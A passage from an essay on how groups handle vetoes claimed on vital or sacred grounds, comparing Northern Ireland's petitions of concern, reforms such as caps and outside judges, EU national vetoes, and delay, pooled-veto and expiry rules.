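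In June, another petition defeated an amendment to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14 (Slugger O'Toole, *One Bill, Three Stories, Zero Changes*, 2026). DUP leader Gavin Robinson publicly appealed for two more signatures. In the Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility*, he argues that the change would be reckless after a week of street violence. That may have been his honest view, but opponents pointed out that it had nothing to do with the vital interests of either community.

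The third petition stopped a bill requiring a staffing plan for schools that teach in Irish. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that Robinson linked it to the "arrogance" of Sinn Féin, the nationalist party behind the bill, over Drumcree, a long dispute about a Protestant parade through a mainly Catholic area. Two weeks earlier, the DUP had announced measures against Sinn Féin's Assembly business over the dispute, according to Love Ballymena's *DUP threatens to block Sinn Féin business at Stormont* (2026). The Ulster Unionist leader, whose party also signed the petition, said the bill was expensive and duplicated existing work. On 24 November, the bill fell even though 43 of the 73 members present supported it (Tuairisc.ie, *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*). People may hold the parade route sacred, but here their party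 used the grievance to block a bill about something else.

All three proposals failed despite the waiting period. The two-party rule prevents one party from acting alone, but several unionist parties can still supply the signatures together.

### Lists, caps and outside judges

Schwartz suggested limiting petitions to a closed list of subjects, such as flags, culture, identity and the legacy of the conflict. This would have stopped the petition on criminal responsibility. It would probably have allowed the one on Irish-language schools, because the subject is cultural even if a parade motivated the petition. It would also exclude sincere people whose sacred value is not on the list, perhaps including religious opponents of same-sex marriage.

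Jonathan Tonge, a politics professor, thought such a list would be too hard to define. In Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021), he proposes allowing each party only one or two petitions per Assembly term. The DUP would have had to choose among its 82 petitions. But the Assembly would have to decide how to count the 47 welfare amendments. Counting them as one petition would let a party block many separate measures with a single claim, while counting them as 47 would let a government exhaust its opponents' allowance by dividing a bill into pieces.

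CAJ would like the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission to decide whether a petition is valid. The Stormont Brake is a partial precedent. It lets 30 members ask the UK government to stop a change in EU rules from applying in Northern Ireland. 4ni's *Alliance Criticises Failed DUP Stormont Brake Bid* (2026) reports that the government turned down a DUP request in November 2026 because it did not meet the legal threshold. An outside judge can stop claims that fall outside the rule, but the judge may have interests too. The UK government, for example, was preparing for a summit with the EU when it turned down the request.

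### National vetoes in the European Union

European governments once had a veto over decisions that affected their vital interests. In 1965 France boycotted meetings of the European Economic Community, partly to stop its partners from outvoting it. In the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966, governments agreed that when a majority vote would affect a country's "very important interests", they would look for a solution everyone could accept. France added that talks should then continue until everyone agreed. Nobody defined "very important", so each government judged its own claim.

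In practice, the other governments decided whether to respect a veto under the Luxembourg compromise. In 1982 Britain invoked the compromise to block an increase in farm prices while it was arguing about its contribution to the Community's budget. The other governments thought Britain's vital interest was in the budget, not farm prices, and most of them voted the increase through. West Germany had more success in 1985, when it blocked a cut in grain prices.

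Recent disputes mostly involve decisions that need unanimity, where a government can refuse without claiming that anything vital is at stake. In December 2025, Hungary blocked the EU's annual conclusions on admitting new members. The other 26 states supported a statement by the Danish presidency, according to European Western Balkans' *Hungary vetoes Council conclusions, Denmark issues Presidency conclusions* (2025). That month, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia opposed further support for Ukraine but chose not to block a €90 billion loan package. Gros, in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, thinks this decisively weakened national vetoes. Nadi, Finn and Kirjas (2026) are less convinced, since the loan did not get final approval until 23 April 2026.

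In June 2026, Hungary dropped its objection to opening the first part of Ukraine's EU membership talks, after the two countries reached an agreement on minority rights (TVP World's *Ukraine opens first EU accession talks as Hungary drops veto*). If Hungary was sincerely concerned about ethnic Hungarians in Ukraine, we would expect it to drop its objection once it had obtained protection for them. But Hungary had also changed its prime minister since December, so we can't tell how much the agreement mattered.

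### Delay, allies and expiry

A group can let objectors delay a project rather than veto it. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but cannot stop them permanently. Suppose an objector can delay the road for a year, which would reduce the supporters' gain of 7 by 0.7. The supporters would pay at most 0.7 to avoid the delay, so a bluffer could no longer get nearly 7. A sincere objector gains time to find another route or to move the graves with proper rites. But if moving them would be a desecration, the delay only postpones the loss.

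The rules could also require a second group to support every veto. Nadi and colleagues propose a "pooled veto" for the EU, so that no government could block a decision alone. This stops a group from bluffing on its own, but two bluffing groups could agree to support each other's claims. It also denies a veto to a community whose sacred value nobody else shares, which may be the community that most needs protection. The second group could instead certify only that the claimant's conviction is real, whether or not it agrees.

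Finally, a block could expire unless the objector renews it. A bluffer who has since sold the noisy house would probably not bother. But each renewal is also a chance to bargain. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia used to need unanimous renewal every six months, so each government had two chances a year to ask for something in return. The June 2026 summit backed renewing them for twelve months, which reduces that to one chance a year.

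Expiry dates are hardest on people whose objections are permanent. The graves will mean as much to Miriam in ten years, but by then she may be too ill to attend a meeting and say so. The group could let her renew her objection by post or name someone to renew it for her, and it should contact her before treating her silence as consent.
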